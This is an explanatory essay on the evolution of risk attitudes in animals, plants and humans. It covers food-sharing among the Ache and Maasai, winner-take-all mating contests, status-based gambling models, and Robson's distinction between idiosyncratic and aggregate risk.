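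Animals usually avoid variable amounts of food but almost always prefer variable waiting times. The energy budget rule does not obviously predict this pattern, but perception can also explain it. In *Preferences for Fixed and Variable Food Sources*, Bateson and Kacelnik (1995) offered starlings a fixed option of 5 units of food after 20 seconds. The birds preferred it to an option that gave 3 or 7 units after the same delay. But they chose it less often than an option that gave 5 units after either 2.5 or 60.5 seconds, although the average wait for that option was 31.5 seconds. Scalar utility theory predicts the preference for the variable delay, because a shorter wait is better and the geometric mean of the two delays is only 12.3 seconds.

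Bateson favours another explanation for the preference for variable delays. A starling may work out the rate of food for each visit and then average the rates. The short delay gives 2 units a second and the long one 0.08, which average to about 1.04, compared with 0.25 for the fixed option. The bird should then be indifferent between the variable option and a fixed delay of 4.8 seconds, the harmonic mean. Bateson reports that the data on delays support this explanation both qualitatively and quantitatively.

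Learning can have similar effects. An animal that gets nothing on its first few tries of a variable option may stop trying it and never learn that it yields as much on average as the alternative. An animal that gives most weight to recent meals will rate the same option highly after a run of wins and poorly after a run of losses. Buchkremer and Reinhold (2010), in *The emergence of variance-sensitivity with successful decision rules*, argue that sensitivity to variance can arise as a by-product of rules that are good at finding food. If so, selection shaped how animals learn, and their attitude to risk is a side effect.

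None of these explanations covers all the evidence either. Scalar utility theory always predicts that animals will prefer a sure amount to an even gamble with the same average. Houston and Rosenström list 15 studies that found the opposite, in pigeons, rats, monkeys, apes, humans and Siberian jays. They also reject the common argument that animals must avoid variable food because each extra unit of food feels smaller than the last. That would follow only if animals averaged their perceptions of past rewards, and the argument gives no reason to think they do.

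### A second threshold, and pea plants

An animal may need one amount of food to survive and a larger amount to breed. Suppose it needs 10 units to survive and 14 to breed as well. Suppose also that survival alone is worth 5 and survival with breeding is worth 7, the values that Houston and Rosenström use. A sure 12 units is then worth 5. An even gamble on 10 or 14 is worth 6, because the animal always survives and breeds half the time. An even gamble on 6 or 18 is worth only 3.5, because the animal starves half the time. All three options average 12 units, and the best is the one with moderate variance. Hurly and Oseen found a preference for moderate variance in rufous hummingbirds in 1999, and Hurly later explained it with two thresholds.

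The second threshold makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute, because risk-seeking can also be the best choice for well-fed animals. An animal's social position can also affect its attitude to risk. Ratikainen, Wright and Kazem (2010), in *Social class influences degree of variance sensitivity in wild Siberian jays*, found that breeding birds preferred highly variable food, while unrelated subordinates preferred less variable food.

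The best-known recent test used pea plants. Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh (2016) split each plant's roots between two pots with the same average level of nutrients, one constant and the other variable. When the average was low, the plants grew more roots in the variable pot, and when it was high, they grew more in the constant one. The energy budget rule predicts this switch, which the plants made without a brain. The University of Oxford's *Not so pea-brained after all! Pea plants demonstrate ability to ‘gamble’* presented the result as the first such finding in plants.

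The experimenters were more cautious, suggesting that the pattern might come partly from the way roots respond to nitrogen, which need not have evolved to deal with variability. Houston and Rosenström also doubt that the rule applies to a growing plant. In the model, a bird's survival depends only on the total food it has by nightfall, regardless of the order in which it found the food. A plant that has rich soil first and poor soil later will probably grow differently from one that has them in the reverse order, even if the total is the same.

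## Food sharing among foragers and the risk it cannot remove

The birds in the energy budget experiments fed alone, so each one bore all of its own bad luck. People who live by hunting and gathering usually share food, especially meat, so a hunter who catches nothing can still eat. Sharing helps, even though it doesn't create more food, because an extra meal is worth more to someone who has eaten little than to someone who has eaten plenty.

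In the earlier gamble on 1 or 25 units of food, where the number of offspring is the square root of food, foragers who eat only their own catches have 3 offspring on average. If a large band pools its catches and divides them equally, and each catch is independent of the others, everyone gets close to 13 units and has about √13, or 3.61, offspring. If offspring were proportional to food, pooling would not change the total number of offspring.

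Sharing also changes which gambles are worth taking. In a large band whose members all hunt and share by the same rule, the gamble's certainty equivalent rises from 9 units to 13, so selection favours the gamble over a sure 10 or 12 units. Sharing can therefore make it worthwhile to hunt large animals that usually get away.

### How many sharers are enough

Suppose n foragers pool their catches. Each catch has variance σ², and any two catches have correlation r. A share is the average of n catches, so its variance follows Frank and Slatkin's formula for the average success of a type:

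σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)rσ².

This is the sum of n variances of σ² each and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ² each, divided by n². In the example, σ is 12 units of food.

| Foragers in the pool | Standard deviation of a share, r = 0 | Average offspring, r = 0 | Standard deviation of a share, r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 3.00 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 3.30 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 3.48 | 7.9 |
| 6 | 4.9 | 3.53 | 7.3 |
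| 10 | 3.8 | 3.56 | 6.8 |
| 30 | 2.2 | 3.59 | 6.3 |
| Very many | 0 | 3.61 | 6.0 |

When catches are independent, two foragers who share food get half of the possible gain in offspring, and six get 87% of it. When catches have a correlation r above zero, the standard deviation of each person's share never falls below σ√r, however many people join, where σ is the standard deviation of one forager's catch. A correlation of 0.25 therefore leaves at least half of the original standard deviation.

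In 1986, Winterhalder used simulations to compare two ways foragers can reduce risk, sharing food and changing their diet. Changing the diet helped little, but pooling food among a handful of foragers removed most of the variation in their food supply, provided that their catches were not closely correlated. Real bands are big enough for this but too small to eliminate chance. Robson and Robalino put the typical hunter-gatherer group at around 30 people and consider the remaining randomness small but possibly important. Many of those 30 are children, so the number of hunters is closer to ten.

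### What kind of risk remains

After pooling, everyone in the band eats the same amount. Each member's food supply varies much less than before, but it now rises and falls with everyone else's. Within the band, sharing therefore replaces large idiosyncratic risks with a smaller aggregate one. It does not change any risk the members already had in common.

The effect of this common outcome on selection depends on how widely it is shared. If a type lives in many bands and each band has its own luck, good and bad years average out across the bands. The risk is then idiosyncratic again, with one draw per band instead of one per person. This requires bands to split or exchange members often enough that no lineage stays tied to a single band. If a type lived in only one band, that band's luck would be aggregate risk. A region-wide drought is aggregate risk for every type that lives there, however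 each band divides its food.

The two kinds of season from the earlier example show how large these effects are. In a good season 75% of foragers catch 25 units, and in a bad one 25% do, so r is 0.25. A large band that pools its food gets 19 units each in good seasons and 7 in bad ones. The table gives the long-run growth factor of a type that lives in many large bands.

| How far luck is shared | Everyone eats their own catch | Each band pools its food |
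|---|---|---|
| Every catch is independent | 3.00 | 3.61 |
| Each band has its own good and bad seasons | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| The whole region has the same seasons | 2.83 | 3.40 |
| Everyone in the region succeeds or fails together | 2.24 | 2.24 |

Pooling food still helps a great deal when good and bad seasons affect the whole region at once, because it evens out meals within each season. But it can't move food from a good season to a bad one. When everyone succeeds or fails together, sharing has no effect because there are no differences to even out.

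Bands whose seasons vary independently could do better by sharing with one another. If enough of them did, everyone would get 13 units every year and the growth factor would return to 3.61. Sharing with distant partners can remove the risk of a bad season that affects a whole band, because other bands may have a good season that year. Only storage or partners outside the region could remove the risk of a regional drought.

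Equal sharing can even be harmful when food is close to the minimum needed to survive. If everyone needs 10 units to live and the pooled share is 9, the whole band starves, whereas an unequal division would save some of its members. The band is in the same position as the hungry bird, which should gamble because the 9 units it can count on are too few to keep it alive.

### The Ache

The best-known measurements of sharing come from the Northern Ache of eastern Paraguay, who lived entirely by foraging until the 1970s. For *Food Sharing among Ache Hunter-Gatherers of Eastern Paraguay* (1984), Kaplan, Hill and colleagues accompanied nine foraging trips in 1981 and 1982, spending 81 days in the forest. The bands had 15 to 28 members, including 9.6 men on average. They stored almost no food, and game provided 60–80% of their calories. The researchers weighed, counted or measured nearly all the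 food and made about 5,500 records of who ate what and who had acquired it.

The table gives the percentage of these records in which the food came from someone other than the eater or the eater's spouse, parents, children or siblings.

| Food | Men | Women | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat | 89% | 86% | 84% |
| Honey | 79% | 79% | 86% |
| Gathered food | 62% | 54% | 71% |
| Food brought from the mission | 60% | 38% | 50% |

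The Ache thus shared meat the most and food from the mission, which did not depend on luck in the forest, the least. This is roughly what risk pooling predicts. But the Ache did not always share everything with everyone. Gurven, Hill and Jakugi (2004) report in *Why Do Foragers Share and Sharers Forage?* that on two-week forest trips, each family gave some food to about 97% of the other families. At a permanent settlement, families still gave away 90% of their game and 76% of their crops, but a given item went to only three of the 23 other families on average.

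Food is more predictable at the settlement, so there is less risk to pool. But the settlement is also larger and more private, and producing food there takes less cooperation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of risk. The forest bands are not random samples either. Gurven and colleagues found that men who shared food at the settlement were more likely to go foraging together, so some of the generosity in the forest may reflect who chose to go.

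### Gifts of cattle among the Maasai

Maasai herders in Kenya and Tanzania pool risk through long-term partnerships instead of dividing each day's food. They call such a partnership *osotua*, their word for umbilical cord. A herder may ask a partner for livestock only when in need, and only for the amount needed. The partner gives if he can do so without endangering his own herd, and the gift creates no debt. The Maasai have a separate system, *esile*, for livestock loans that must be repaid.

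The osotua rule avoids the danger of equal sharing near a threshold. Suppose a family needs 64 cattle, and two partners have 70 and 50. An equal split would leave both with 60, which is too few. Under osotua, the richer partner keeps at least 64, so at least one herd remains viable.

*Cooperation in an Uncertain World* (Aktipis, de Aguiar and colleagues, 2016) compares two ways of sharing livestock in a simulation of paired households. Each household started with 70 animals and needed at least 64. Herds grew by 3.4% a year on average but suffered random losses from drought or disease. Pairs that gave according to need kept their herds alive longer than pairs that kept accounts, and both did better than pairs that exchanged nothing.

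The simulation also shows that pooling links partners' outcomes. The survival times of the two partners' herds had a correlation of about zero without transfers, 0.40 when partners kept accounts, and 0.54 when they gave according to need. The households faced less risk overall, but more of the remaining risk was common to both. Neither system consistently did better than no exchange unless households gave at least 80% of the time when their rules called for it.

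In *Need-Based Transfers Enhance Resilience to Shocks*, Campennì, Cronk and Aktipis (2021) extended the model to networks of 30 to 100 households over 100 years. They varied the probability that a loss would hit every household at once and ran 528 combinations of settings 10,000 times each. More households survived in larger networks, and fewer survived when losses were more often shared. Need-based giving did better than lending when shared losses were rare, because lenders cut off partners who failed to repay and so lost people who might have helped them later. When the probability of a shared loss was above 0.7, the two systems did equally badly.

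This matches what the formula implies for a high r, and the Maasai provide a historical case. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, drought and epidemics struck them and their livestock together over 19 years. The Maasai call it *Emutai*, roughly "the wiping out". Social relations broke down, and sections of the Maasai fought a civil war. Herders try to guard against smaller disasters by choosing partners in different ecological zones. The highlands have more water but more disease than the dry lowlands, so partners in the two zones are less likely to be in trouble at the same time.

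Hao, Armbruster and Hütt (2015), in *Node Survival in Networks under Correlated Attacks*, simulated 100 households over 50 years, varying how disasters clustered while keeping their average number the same. Clustering in time lowered survival, while clustering in space raised it because disasters kept hitting the same few places, including ones where the herds had already died out. Sharing does not explain this increase, which occurred even without gifts, but support networks did raise survival rates by more than 50%.

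### Why people give food away

A band that shares food may grow faster than one whose members eat alone, but a member who takes food and gives none does better than those who share. Anthropologists have proposed several reasons why people share anyway. Sharing for any of these reasons would even out people's food as a side effect, so showing that sharing reduces risk doesn't show why it exists.

Kinship is the easiest explanation to test. If the Ache shared in order to help relatives, a hunter's wife and children should get more of his meat than others. Kaplan and colleagues compared the records with what random distribution would produce. Wives ate their husbands' meat 104 times, against an expected 102. Children ate their parents' meat 105 times, against an expected 87, but the researchers did not count this difference as significant because they ran so many tests. Hunters ate from their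 own kills less than half as often as expected, in keeping with a taboo at the time. However, children ate food their parents had gathered about twice as often as expected. Kinship can explain part of the sharing of gathered food but very little of the sharing of meat.

Another explanation is tolerated theft, in which the owner gives up food because defending it isn't worth the trouble. In the running example, suppose one hunter has 25 units and a neighbour has 1. If they split the food equally, the hunter has 1.39 fewer offspring and the neighbour has 2.61 more, so the neighbour has more reason to fight for the food than the hunter has to keep it. Tolerated theft depends on the same diminishing returns that make pooling useful, and it also predicts that people will share large animals the most. But under tolerated theft, a hungry neighbour gets a share whether or not the neighbour has ever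 given anything back.

Under reciprocity, by contrast, people give when they are lucky so that others will give to them later. Kaplan and Hill compared five explanations in *Food Sharing Among Ache Foragers* (1985) and found that the sharing of meat and honey fitted both tolerated theft and reciprocity, with some qualifications. Some foragers produced more than others over the long term, so the exchange was not fully balanced. Insurance against bad luck could explain why a good hunter gives after a lucky day, but not why he would spend years giving a less skilled hunter more than he gets back.

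Later evidence is mixed. Gurven (2004), in *Reciprocal altruism and food sharing decisions among Hiwi and Ache hunter–gatherers*, found that how much people gave depended on what they received, which favours reciprocity over tolerated theft. But Hawkes (1993), in *Why Hunter-Gatherers Work*, argued that the evidence from the !Kung, Ache and Hadza does not support the insurance explanation. *Hadza meat sharing* reached the same conclusion for the Hadza of Tanzania, where a successful hunter doesn't control who gets the meat and so can't reserve it for people who have fed him before. The study suggests that he hunts partly to gain status as a desirable neighbour, which is related to the idea that hunters are showing off. Robson and Robalino also mention that good hunters may have been especially attractive as mates. Hunters who want status may choose large, unpredictable prey because a big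 kill feeds and impresses many people, and the lower risk for everyone else would then be a by-product.

Recent models suggest that motives for sharing may differ between people and between parts of the same system. In *Modularity of food-sharing networks minimises the risk for individual and group starvation*, hunters exchanged food at high rates only in the networks that minimized variability. Other goals produced different patterns of exchange, so reciprocity alone does not show that people are trying to reduce risk. *In need-based sharing, sharing is more important than need* simulated two ways of cheating in partnerships like osotua. Refusing to help always harmed the refuser in the long run, and the harm grew with the number of partners, whereas asking for help without needing it did the asker little or no harm. Self-interest can therefore keep people giving even when nobody tracks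 debts, but it gives them much less reason to ask only when they are in need.

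## Competition for rank and mates as a reason to gamble

A hunter who wants status has to outdo other hunters, so a reliable catch of average size may add little to his status. Males that compete for mates can face the same problem. If only the most successful males breed, a male with a middling result leaves no more offspring than one with nothing. Selection can then favour a gamble that lowers his average result but gives him a chance of coming first.

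### A threshold for finding a mate

*An Evolutionary Model of Taste for Risk* (Rubin and Paul, 1979) assumes that men seek mates rather than wealth. Collins (2011) explains the reasoning in *What is the objective?* A man whose income is too low to attract a mate gains nothing from a slightly higher income that is still too low, but gains a great deal from one that is high enough. Once he has a mate, he would need a much higher income to attract a second, while even a small loss of income could make him lose the first.

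Suppose a man needs an income of 10 to have one mate and 20 to have two. A bachelor can choose a steady job that pays 8 or a venture that pays 4 or 11 with equal probability. The venture pays only 7.5 on average, but it gives him a 50% chance of a mate, while the job gives him none. A man who already earns 11 and has a mate should turn down an even gamble on 8 or 16. It would raise his average income to 12, but he would have a 50% chance of losing his mate and no chance of gaining a second. The model therefore predicts that young, unmated men seek risk and that older men with mates avoid it.

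The bachelor is in the same position as a hungry bird that cannot survive until nightfall on the sure food. But unlike the bird's food requirement, which depends on its own body, the income he needs depends on what his rivals have. If every man's income doubled, the income he needs would probably rise too.

### Rank in the distribution of wealth

In 1948 the economists Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage asked why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. They proposed that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before at low and high levels of wealth, but more than the one before over a range in between, where people would gamble. Their theory did not explain why this range lies where it does, and general economic growth would carry people out of it.

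Robson (1992), in *Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Private and Social Attitudes to Risk*, explained the middle range by assuming that people care about their rank as well as their wealth. In the simplest version, a person with wealth w has utility

V(w) = u(w) + βF(w),

where u(w) is the utility of wealth itself, F(w) is the share of the population that is poorer, and β is the importance of rank. People accept small fair bets where the second derivative of V is positive:

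V″(w) = u″(w) + βf′(w).

Here f is the density of the population at each level of wealth. The first term is negative because of diminishing returns. The second is positive where f increases with wealth, which in a single-peaked distribution means below the most common level of wealth. If β is large enough, some people in that range will gamble.

Suppose a woman in a small town has 30 units of wealth. Ten people have between 20 and 30 units, and thirty have between 30 and 40. If she bets 10 units on a fair coin, she will rise thirty places or fall ten, an average gain of ten places. If u(w) is the square root of wealth, the bet lowers her expected utility from wealth by about 0.08, so it is worth taking if she values each place at more than 0.008 units of utility, about as much as she gets from 0.09 units of wealth. If everyone's wealth grows, the range of wealth in which people gamble can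 move up with it.

But whenever a gambler gains a place in the ranking, someone else loses one. Robson's 1990 working paper on the same model shows that banning such bets generally raises total welfare if the original distribution is efficient. It also shows that near-equality is unstable, because a small win would lift a gambler past many people. The concern for rank is an assumption in this model. Robson explains it half-jokingly by suggesting that the caveman with the largest mammoth won the most desirable dinner companion.

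Another paper by Robson, *The evolution of attitudes to risk* (1996), made the link to mating explicit. In its model, men can have several wives, and a woman chooses a man by how much of his wealth she would receive. She would rather be the second wife of a man with 10 units than the only wife of a man with 4, so the wealth a man needs to attract a wife depends on how much his rivals have. *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1999) states that men in Robson's model who gamble at all choose very risky gambles.

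### A tournament of ten

Suppose males compete in groups of ten, and the one with the highest score gets all the mates, with ties broken at random. If all ten take a sure score of 2, each wins one time in ten. A male who instead gambles on 3 or 0 with equal probability averages only 1.5, but he beats nine cautious rivals half the time.

If a group has k gamblers, the chance that at least one of them scores 3 is 1 − (½)^k, and they share that chance equally. A cautious male can win only if every gambler scores 0.

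| Gamblers in the group | Chance of winning for each gambler | Chance of winning for each cautious male |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10% |
| 1 | 50% | 5.6% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 19.4% | 0.6% |
| 9 | 11.1% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 10% | – |

Gamblers do better than cautious males in every mixed group, so they take over the population. A cautious newcomer among gamblers wins only if all nine rivals score 0, which happens once in 512 contests. Yet the gamblers end up no better off than the cautious males they replaced, because each still wins one contest in ten. If the score is food, they also have a quarter less of it on average than the cautious males had.

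The result depends on each male having his own luck. If one coin toss decided the outcome for every gambler in the population, a rare gambling type would almost disappear the first time it lost, because its members would then win only in groups with no cautious males. Shared luck also means that the gamble cannot raise one gambler above another. So competition for rank gives males a reason to take idiosyncratic risks, but not to join a gamble that everyone else is taking.

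### When winner-take-all contests favour risk

Dekel and Scotchmer found that contests such as patent races favour risk-takers only under certain conditions, whereas economists had long assumed that they do so in general. In their main model, a very large population splits at random into groups of equal size in each generation. The winning male in each group leaves as many offspring as the group has members, and they inherit his choice of gamble. A gamble takes over if the males who choose it win more than their proportional share in every possible mixed group.

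Whether gambling spreads depends on group size. Suppose the gamble in the tournament gives a score of 3 only one time in three, and otherwise 0. In pairs, the gambler beats a cautious rival only a third of the time, so caution prevails. In groups of four, each type does better when it is rare, so both persist. In groups of five or more, gambling displaces caution. Even a gamble with a one in ten chance of scoring 3, which averages 0.3, displaces the sure 2 in groups of at least 35.

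One gamble tail dominates another if it is more likely to exceed some score and at least as likely to exceed every higher score. When groups are large enough, the winner almost always has a very high score, so selection favours the gamble that tail dominates the rest, however badly it turns out for the losers.

There is no such rule for small groups. Dekel and Scotchmer compare three options for contests between two males, each with an average score of 1:

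- a two-thirds chance of 1.5, and otherwise 0
- a sure 1
- a one-third chance of 2.5, and otherwise 0.25

The first option beats the second two-thirds of the time, and the second beats the third just as often. But the third beats the first in five contests out of nine, so riskier options are not consistently better or worse.

The result also changes if the whole population competes in one contest and the winner fathers the entire next generation. A gamble on 1 or 2 at even odds is never worse than a gamble on 0 or 2 at even odds. When there are many separate contests, the first gamble takes over because it wins more often in groups where nobody scores 2. In one very large contest, somebody almost always scores 2, so the lower scores hardly matter. If offspring occasionally mutate from one type to the other, each type then makes up nearly the whole population about half the time. A gamble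 is reliably favoured in this setting only if it has some chance of a score its rival can never reach, the population is large, and mutations are rare. The gamble on 3 or 0 meets the first condition when the alternative is a sure 2.

Real animals do not compete in a single contest of this kind. Dekel and Scotchmer point to lions, baboons and elephant seals, whose dominance hierarchies resemble winner-take-all contests in small groups. In one sample of elephant seals, fewer than 9% of the males ever bred. But the theory's support for a general taste for risk is weakest in small groups.

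### Unequal wealth and unequal prizes

*The Equilibrium Distribution of Income and the Market for Status* (Becker, Murphy and Werning, 2003) describes a market in which people buy status, which makes their other consumption more valuable to them. As in Robson's model, people with similar wealth want to gamble, and they stop once wealth is unequal enough. Both models therefore suggest that people in more equal societies take more risks, but a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries by Armin Falk and colleagues found more risk-taking in countries with more inequality.

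Hopkins (2018), in *Inequality and Risk-Taking Behaviour*, offers a way to reconcile the theory with this finding by separating inequality in wealth from inequality in prizes. In the model, people start with different amounts of wealth and can take fair bets, then divide their wealth between consumption and a contest for ranked prizes, such as social positions or marriage partners. Richer people spend more on the contest and win better prizes. Extra wealth improves a person's prize most when the prizes differ widely in value or when many rivals have similar wealth, and these conditions encourage gambling.

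The table uses Hopkins's numerical example, in which wealth and prizes are spread evenly over each range and utility is the product of consumption and prize, raised to the power 0.4.

| Starting wealth | Value of prizes | Who accepts small fair bets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | Nobody |
| 1 to 5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | The poorest 36% |
| 0.5 to 5.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | The poorest 9% |

Hopkins writes that nobody gambles in the last case, but under the model's equations a small group at the bottom still does. In the model, risk-taking rises with inequality in prizes and falls with inequality in starting wealth. If countries differ more in their prizes than in their starting wealth, people will take more risks in the more unequal countries. This could explain the survey, but the model could equally explain the opposite result, so a test would need separate measurements of prizes. Hopkins suggests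 marriage customs as one possible source of these measurements.

The models also differ on who gambles. In the earlier ones, most gambling is in the middle of the distribution, while in Hopkins's example it is at the bottom. Lottery sales fit Hopkins's example better. Haisley notes in *Loving a Bad Bet* that people with low incomes spend a larger share of their income on tickets, even though lotteries pay back only about half of what players spend.

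### Evidence on men, young adults and status

Men report more willingness to take risks than women. *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits* describes a German panel of more than 20,000 people in which Dohmen and colleagues found a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation, after allowing for income, marital status and other differences. The researchers also checked the survey question against choices between lotteries. Older people were less willing to take risks than younger people. The age and sex differences both fit Rubin and Paul's prediction, but the gap between the sexes is small. If answers are normally distributed, a randomly chosen man is more willing to take risks than a randomly chosen woman only about 57% of the time. Robson concedes that the simple mating models seem to exaggerate the difference.

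The size of the gap also depends on the measure. *Heterogeneity in Risk-Taking During the COVID-19 Pandemic* used four measures in two British samples. Men were more tolerant of risk on all four, but in the nationally representative sample the difference was not statistically significant on the two tasks with real incentives. In *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*, Asp, Abed and Millroth (2026) found that people's general attitude to risk poorly predicts how often they take risks.

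The timing of the gender gap in risk-taking is a problem for the mating explanation. In a representative group of British adolescents, *Risk-taking to obtain reward* reports average risk-taking scores of 57.6% for boys and 48.3% for girls at age 11, and 55.6% and 48.1% at age 14. If competition for mates were the main cause, the gap should widen around puberty, but it narrowed slightly. Among adults, *Gender gaps in patience, risk-taking, trust, and prosociality* finds smaller gaps in younger cohorts, although young adults compete hardest for mates. Neither result rules out an evolved difference, but upbringing and social roles seem to matter too.

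Hill and Buss (2010) proposed in *Risk and relative social rank* that concern about rank makes people gamble, and experiments can test this more directly. In *Relative Deprivation*, researchers gave participants feedback meant to make them feel worse off than others. This made them, especially the men, less risk averse when they played for real money, but had no effect on hypothetical choices. Feeling worse off may not be the only reason people gamble, because in an earlier experiment well-paid people took more risks when they knew about differences in pay.

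*The influence of mortality and socioeconomic status on risk and delayed rewards* describes three attempts in Britain to repeat another well-known result, none of which produced the same pattern. In the original study, Americans who had grown up poorer took more risks after reading a fake news story about rising violence, while those who had grown up richer took fewer.

Even reliable evidence that people gamble for rank would not show that they evolved a taste for status. Hopkins cites studies of sport and finance in which competitors who are behind take more risks. If the prizes depend on rank, they have good reason to, whatever their attitude to status. In 1992, Harold Cole, George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite made a similar argument about marriage. In their model, people care only about their own consumption, but they act as if they cared about rank because relative wealth determines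 whom they can marry. *Recent Developments in Evolution* objects more broadly that theorists can build evolutionary models of many tastes, and that such a model is therefore useful only if it makes predictions that we couldn't get by simply assuming the taste.

### Status and relative fitness

A concern with other people's wealth could also have evolved for reasons unrelated to mates. Robson imagines an individual who experiences every option as either good or bad, depending on whether it is above some threshold. If two options feel the same, the individual chooses between them at random. With the threshold at the median option, the individual picks the worse of two options 25% of the time. If only the best tenth of options feel good, the error rate is 41%. Selection therefore favours a threshold that adapts to the available options.

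In Luis Rayo and Gary Becker's 2007 model of happiness, selection favours individuals who judge their results partly against their neighbours', because neighbours usually face similar conditions and their success shows what is achievable. Someone just below the neighbours' level might then gamble to reach it, even if rank had no effect on mating.

However a preference for status arises, status is different from relative fitness, which is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population average. Status in these models is rank in wealth, which people can observe and try to improve, whereas they need not know or care about their relative fitness. Suppose the richest individual in a population has 6 offspring. If the population average falls from 3 to 1.5, that individual's relative fitness doubles from 2 to 4, but it is still the richest. Rank in wealth affects relative fitness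 only if it affects how many offspring an individual has, as it does in the tournament.

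## Robson's 1996 model of evolved preferences

In a contest for mates, the value of a gamble depends on what rivals do. In Robson's 1996 model, it depends on other individuals' luck even without such a contest, although each individual's expected number of offspring depends only on its own food. A single formula covers shared risk, individual risk, and any combination of the two.

### Deriving the formula

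In each generation the environment is in one of several states, such as a wet year or a dry one. The state is the same for everyone, and state s occurs with probability p(s), regardless of earlier states. Within a state, each individual's luck in finding food is independent of the others'. In state s, a member of a given type gets x units of food with probability q(x|s). An individual with x units has f(x) offspring on average, and f is the same for every type. Types differ only in the gambles they take.

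The first step is to average over the members of a type within one state. Each member's expected number of offspring is

m(s) = Σ q(x|s) f(x),

where the sum runs over all possible amounts of food. If the type has many members, the law of large numbers makes their actual average almost equal to m(s), so the type's numbers grow by that factor.

The next step is to multiply these factors over time. If state s occurs in T(s) of the first T generations, then

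N(T) = N(0) × m(1)^T(1) × m(2)^T(2) × …

Taking logarithms and dividing by T gives the average growth per generation:

(1/T) ln [N(T)/N(0)] = Σ (T(s)/T) ln m(s).

Over many generations, the share of generations spent in state s approaches p(s). The long-run growth rate is therefore

Σ p(s) ln m(s) = Σ p(s) ln [Σ q(x|s) f(x)],

and the type with the highest value takes over. Individual luck is inside the logarithm, where only its average counts. Shared luck is outside, where any variation in m(s) lowers growth.

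In the earlier example with good and bad seasons, m(s) is 4 in a good season and 2 in a bad one. The formula gives a growth rate of ½ ln 4 + ½ ln 2, or about 1.04, which is the natural logarithm of the growth factor of 2.83 found there.

The derivation assumes that a type has many members, but every new type starts with few. If each individual has 0 or 3 offspring with equal probability, the average is 1.5, yet a single founder's line has a 62% chance of dying out. With 20 founders, the chance that all their lines die out is about 1 in 15,000. Robson allows for such early extinctions and finds that, when all risk is idiosyncratic, selection still favours the type with the most expected offspring, provided that the whole population doesn't die out.

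### Diminishing returns and shared luck

If all risk is idiosyncratic, there is only one state, and natural selection favors the type with the highest average of f(x). If all risk is aggregate, everyone gets the same food x(s) in state s, and natural selection favors the type with the highest average of ln f(x(s)). Both are expected-utility rules, so an economist who offered an individual only one kind of gamble would find ordinary preferences, with utility function f for idiosyncratic gambles and ln f for aggregate ones.

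When f is the square root, the gamble on 1 or 25 units of food has the same certainty equivalents as before, 9 units using f and 5 using ln f.

Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, separate the two reasons for caution with a standard measure of risk aversion. For a utility function U, it is −U″/U′, which is larger the more sharply U bends. Half of this number times the variance of a small gamble is roughly what an individual would give up to avoid the risk. For idiosyncratic risk, U is f, so the measure is

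R = −f″/f′.

For aggregate risk, U is ln f. Its first derivative is f′/f and its second is f″/f − (f′/f)², so the measure becomes

−f″/f′ + f′/f = R + f′/f.

The first term comes from diminishing returns to food, and the second from shared luck. The second term is positive whenever more food means more offspring, so in this model selection always favours more caution about aggregate risk than about individual risk.

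When f is the square root of food, both terms equal 1/(2x), so sharing the luck exactly doubles risk aversion. To avoid an even gamble on 12 or 14 units, an individual should give up about 0.019 units if the risk is idiosyncratic and 0.038 if it is aggregate. For an even gamble on 1 or 25 units, each reason for caution lowers the gamble's value by 4 units.

With other relationships between food and offspring, the split is different.

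| Offspring are proportional to | Certainty equivalent, separate luck | Certainty equivalent, shared luck | Loss from diminishing returns | Loss from shared luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| food | 13 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| the square root of food | 9 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| the cube root of food | 7.6 | 5 | 5.4 | 2.6 |

The certainty equivalent under shared luck is 5 in every row because the logarithm of any power of food is a multiple of the logarithm of food. Stronger diminishing returns make individuals more cautious about idiosyncratic risk, but in these cases they don't affect caution about aggregate risk, so an experimenter who tested only shared gambles could not tell the three rows apart.

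Okasha connects this split to an old dispute about human choice. Expected utility theory treats risk aversion and diminishing utility as the same thing, a view the economist Maurice Allais rejected in 1952. Bengt Hansson later illustrated the objection with a professional gambler who prefers one copy of a book to a coin toss for three copies or none. The gambler denies being afraid of risk and has no use for more than one copy. Defenders of the theory reply that a utility function only summarizes a person's choices between gambles, so the two explanations are the same. This reply doesn't work in biology, because a biologist can count the offspring that each amount of food produces without offering any gamble, which makes diminishing returns and the disadvantage of shared luck separate facts.

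### Why some members should gamble

The certainty equivalent of 5 units applies to a type whose members all make the same choice. A type can do better if its members divide themselves between the options. Heller and Nehama use the choice between a sure 2 offspring and a shared gamble on 1 or 5. If a share a of the population gambles, the average number of offspring is 2 + 3a in good years and 2 − a in bad ones. The long-run growth factor is the square root of

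(2 + 3a)(2 − a) = 4 + 4a − 3a².

The slope of this expression, 4 − 6a, is zero when a is two thirds. The population then averages 4 offspring in good years and 4/3 in bad ones, so it grows by a factor of √(16/3), or about 2.31. If everyone gambles, the factor is 2.24, and if nobody does, it is 2. After 100 generations with equally many good and bad years, the mixed population would be about 25 times as large as one in which everyone gambled.

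Compared with the safe option, this gamble gains 150% or loses 50%. The Kelly criterion also gives two thirds as the share of wealth to stake on such a bet. An individual cannot take two thirds of the gamble, but two thirds of a population can take it, whether members choose at random or differ in how cautious they are.

The table shows how the best mix changes with the safe option.

| Sure number of offspring | Best share taking the gamble | Growth factor, best mix | Growth factor, everyone takes the better option |
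|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 | 100% | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| 2 | 67% | 2.31 | 2.24 |
| 2.24 | 50% | 2.42 | 2.24 |
| 2.5 | 33% | 2.58 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 0% | 3.00 | 3.00 |

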